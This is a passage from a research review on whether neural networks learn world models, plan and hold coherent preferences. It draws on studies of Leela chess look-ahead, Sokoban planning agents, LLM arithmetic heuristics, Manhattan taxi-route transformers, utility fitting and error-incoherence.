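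A probe shows only that the information is present. The network may never use it, and a powerful enough probe may compute the answer from the raw position. To guard against the second problem, researchers run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. A successful intervention shows that the output depends on the changed activations, which is the evidence needed to say that a network plans with a model and doesn't merely contain one. Interventions can also mislead, because a crude change may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Jenner and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the replacement activations from a real run on a nearly identical board.

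"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on puzzles chosen because it was likely to look ahead in them, and does not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection.

### Look-ahead that later layers overrule

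*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. This look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

Sandmann and colleagues then asked whether look-ahead determines the network's move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move was the first choice at some middle layer but not at the end. The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles, and interventions had similar but smaller effects.

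The later layers seem to favor safe play over the solution. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network made a quiet move instead. The vector that Sandmann and colleagues added makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and with it the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in another Leela network, which gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By intervening on the network, Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the mistake to too much weight on a defensive consideration.

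The network may still be making good use of its weights despite these mistakes, since a preference for safe moves may be right in most positions. With slightly more run time, it could avoid most of the mistakes. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program could use these estimates by running the network once more for each legal move, which would be a short search.

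### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no model of the game or search procedure. The network does three rounds of computation before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

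Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from the agent's activations, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes sometimes changed when the first one turned out to be blocked.

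To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Using the vectors that the probes had learned, they marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. At the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. In the tests with boxes, it made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. At the first layer, the intervention on boxes succeeded only 56.2% of the time.

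The plans also improve when the agent has more time to compute. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and over those rounds the probes predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent developed the ability to solve more levels with extra time as the plans appeared.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a Sokoban network of this kind builds its plans. Some of its weights encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model in the sense used here. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it.

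The Sokoban results are the best evidence that a small network can learn a world model and learn to plan through training, without anyone building in either. Planning is useful in Sokoban because levels differ too much for stored routes to help and some mistakes can't be undone. The network's layout also matches the board square by square, which makes local rules of movement easy to represent. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

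### Arithmetic from many small rules

Large language models have far more weights than these game players, yet some do arithmetic without a general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in the 8-billion-weight model responds when the answer is between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and together they give 158 the highest total.

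In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to achieve nearly all of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They also examined copies of a different model saved during training. That model relied on such rules from early on, so the rules did not replace an earlier method.

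The result fits Levesque's argument that a task requires a procedure only if it has too many different inputs to store. The prompts used numbers up to 1,000, and only about half a million sums have a total in that range. The 8-billion-weight model also reads each of these numbers as one symbol, so it can't simply add digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read single digits might work differently. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. Since arithmetic is a tiny part of the text a language model learns to predict, a few hundred imprecise rules may also be a reasonable use of its weights.

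### Street maps and force laws

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One network, trained on shortest routes, predicted legal turns nearly every time and found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. A probe could identify the ride's current location from the network's activations 91% of the time.

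Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the network allows the same continuations for two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should. The network passed this test only 10% of the time. The map they drew from the routes of a network trained on random walks contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

These flaws affected performance when the driver had to leave the planned route. The table gives the share of rides that still reached their destination by legal streets when a random legal turn sometimes replaced the network's choice.

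| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes failed despite having enough memory for a map. It had 89 million weights, and a list of where all 9,846 streets lead takes about 120,000 bits. But its training data never contained a detour, so a program could score almost perfectly on that data without a reliable map. To predict random walks, a network has to know the legal turns anywhere in the city, whatever route led there. This agrees with the theorems on recovering a model from an agent's behaviour, which assume that the agent does well on a wide range of tasks. However, the network trained on random walks was also larger and had about 40 times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate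 the effect of the type of route.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. If the network has a world model, its generalisations should depend on the true state of the world. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formula that best described them was nonsensical and differed for each of five samples of solar systems. However, the test is hard because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass. That mass hardly affects the planet's orbit, so the positions contain little information about it.

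In the board game Othello, networks that usually predicted legal moves tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks further to report the whole board, the reported boards often had some pieces wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks therefore resemble value-equivalent models, which keep only what their task requires.

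*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends these tests with sequences chosen to provoke errors. It also warns that a probe may wrongly suggest that a network's world model is sound. The taxi results support this warning, since the probe found the right location nine times out of ten in a network that couldn't handle detours.

### Consistent preferences and erratic errors

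The evidence on coherence comes mainly from language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, analysed models' choices between outcomes and tested how well a utility function fits them. They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the language model will choose A over B with probability

Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) ),

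where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has an average of 1, B has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the predicted probability is 92%. The fit is poor if the choices are not transitive.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improves as language models get larger, and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the method to study models' preferences about education.

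One objection is that a better fit need not mean more coherent values. A small model may choose erratically because it misreads the descriptions, and if so, better reading ability alone would improve the fit. Language models also learn from text in which people largely agree that, for example, a cure is better than an epidemic, and a model that repeats common opinion will look consistent. Another objection is that choices between described outcomes may not predict what a model does when it acts. Comparing two outcomes also takes very little computation, whereas Camara's results on how much computation coherence requires concern many linked decisions at once.

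Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else, the consistency of a model's mistakes. They gave models the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for one whose mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose a small model's answers are 3 units too high on average, with a variance of 16. Its total error is 3² + 16 = 25, and its error-incoherence is 16/25 = 0.64. If a larger model's answers are 1 unit too high on average, with a variance of 4, its total error falls to 5 but its error-incoherence rises to 0.8. The larger model's answers vary less, but a greater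 share of its error is random.

Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This held even among repeated attempts at the same problem. Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion weights, on a fixed set of general-knowledge questions. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

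Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks came closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance as size increased. The researchers infer that a network learns the right goal sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could rank every pair of outcomes consistently and still give a different wrong answer to a hard physics question each time. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's choices fit one ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measure what share of its error changes from one attempt to the next. High error-incoherence is evidence against the idea that a model's failures come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear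 correct answers, where they think training had not rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, they expect that bias would come to make up most of the error as models improved.

Error-incoherence also depends on computation at run time. Averaging the answers from several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions. With 16 attempts, the small model in the example would have an error of 9 + 1 = 10 and an error-incoherence of only 0.1. A tighter limit on computation therefore makes a model's behaviour more erratic even if its weights stay the same. Averaging doesn't help when an agent must act once and can't undo the result.

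### Changing the machine while keeping the task

Testing how limited computation affects world models and goals would require varying the limit on the same task and examining the internals of the resulting networks. Several of these studies do part of this. Ruoss and colleagues trained three sizes of network on the same chess data, but measured only how well they played. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. The dip at four layers suggests that training left at least one of these networks well short of its own bounded optimum.

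Bush and colleagues come closer to testing how limited computation affects world models. They report evidence of planning both in Sokoban agents that do more than three rounds of computation per move and in agents that do only one. So severely limiting computation per move did not eliminate planning, perhaps because the agent can continue its plan from one move to the next. Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same questions, but they measured how consistent the errors were, which is not evidence about world models.

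A fuller experiment could use Sokoban, where tests for planning already exist. Researchers would train networks on the same levels, varying the number of weights and the rounds per move separately. If limited memory favours models, small networks with plenty of rounds should depend on their plans at least as much as large ones do. Large networks with a single round and no memory between moves should depend on their plans less if limited run time favours stored answers. Researchers could measure this dependence with the interventions of Bush and colleagues, and use levels with unfamiliar layouts to check whether the networks have something more general than a collection of rules. To test coherence, they could give boxes different values and offer the networks increasingly large sets of linked choices.

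A small network might still lack a planner only because training failed to find one, even if the best network of that size has one. To test this, researchers could start some runs from random weights and others from weights that already implement a planner. If the second group kept its planner and scored higher, that would suggest the first group lacked one because training failed to find it. If further training removed the planner and the score rose, that would be evidence that the best network of that size doesn't use one.
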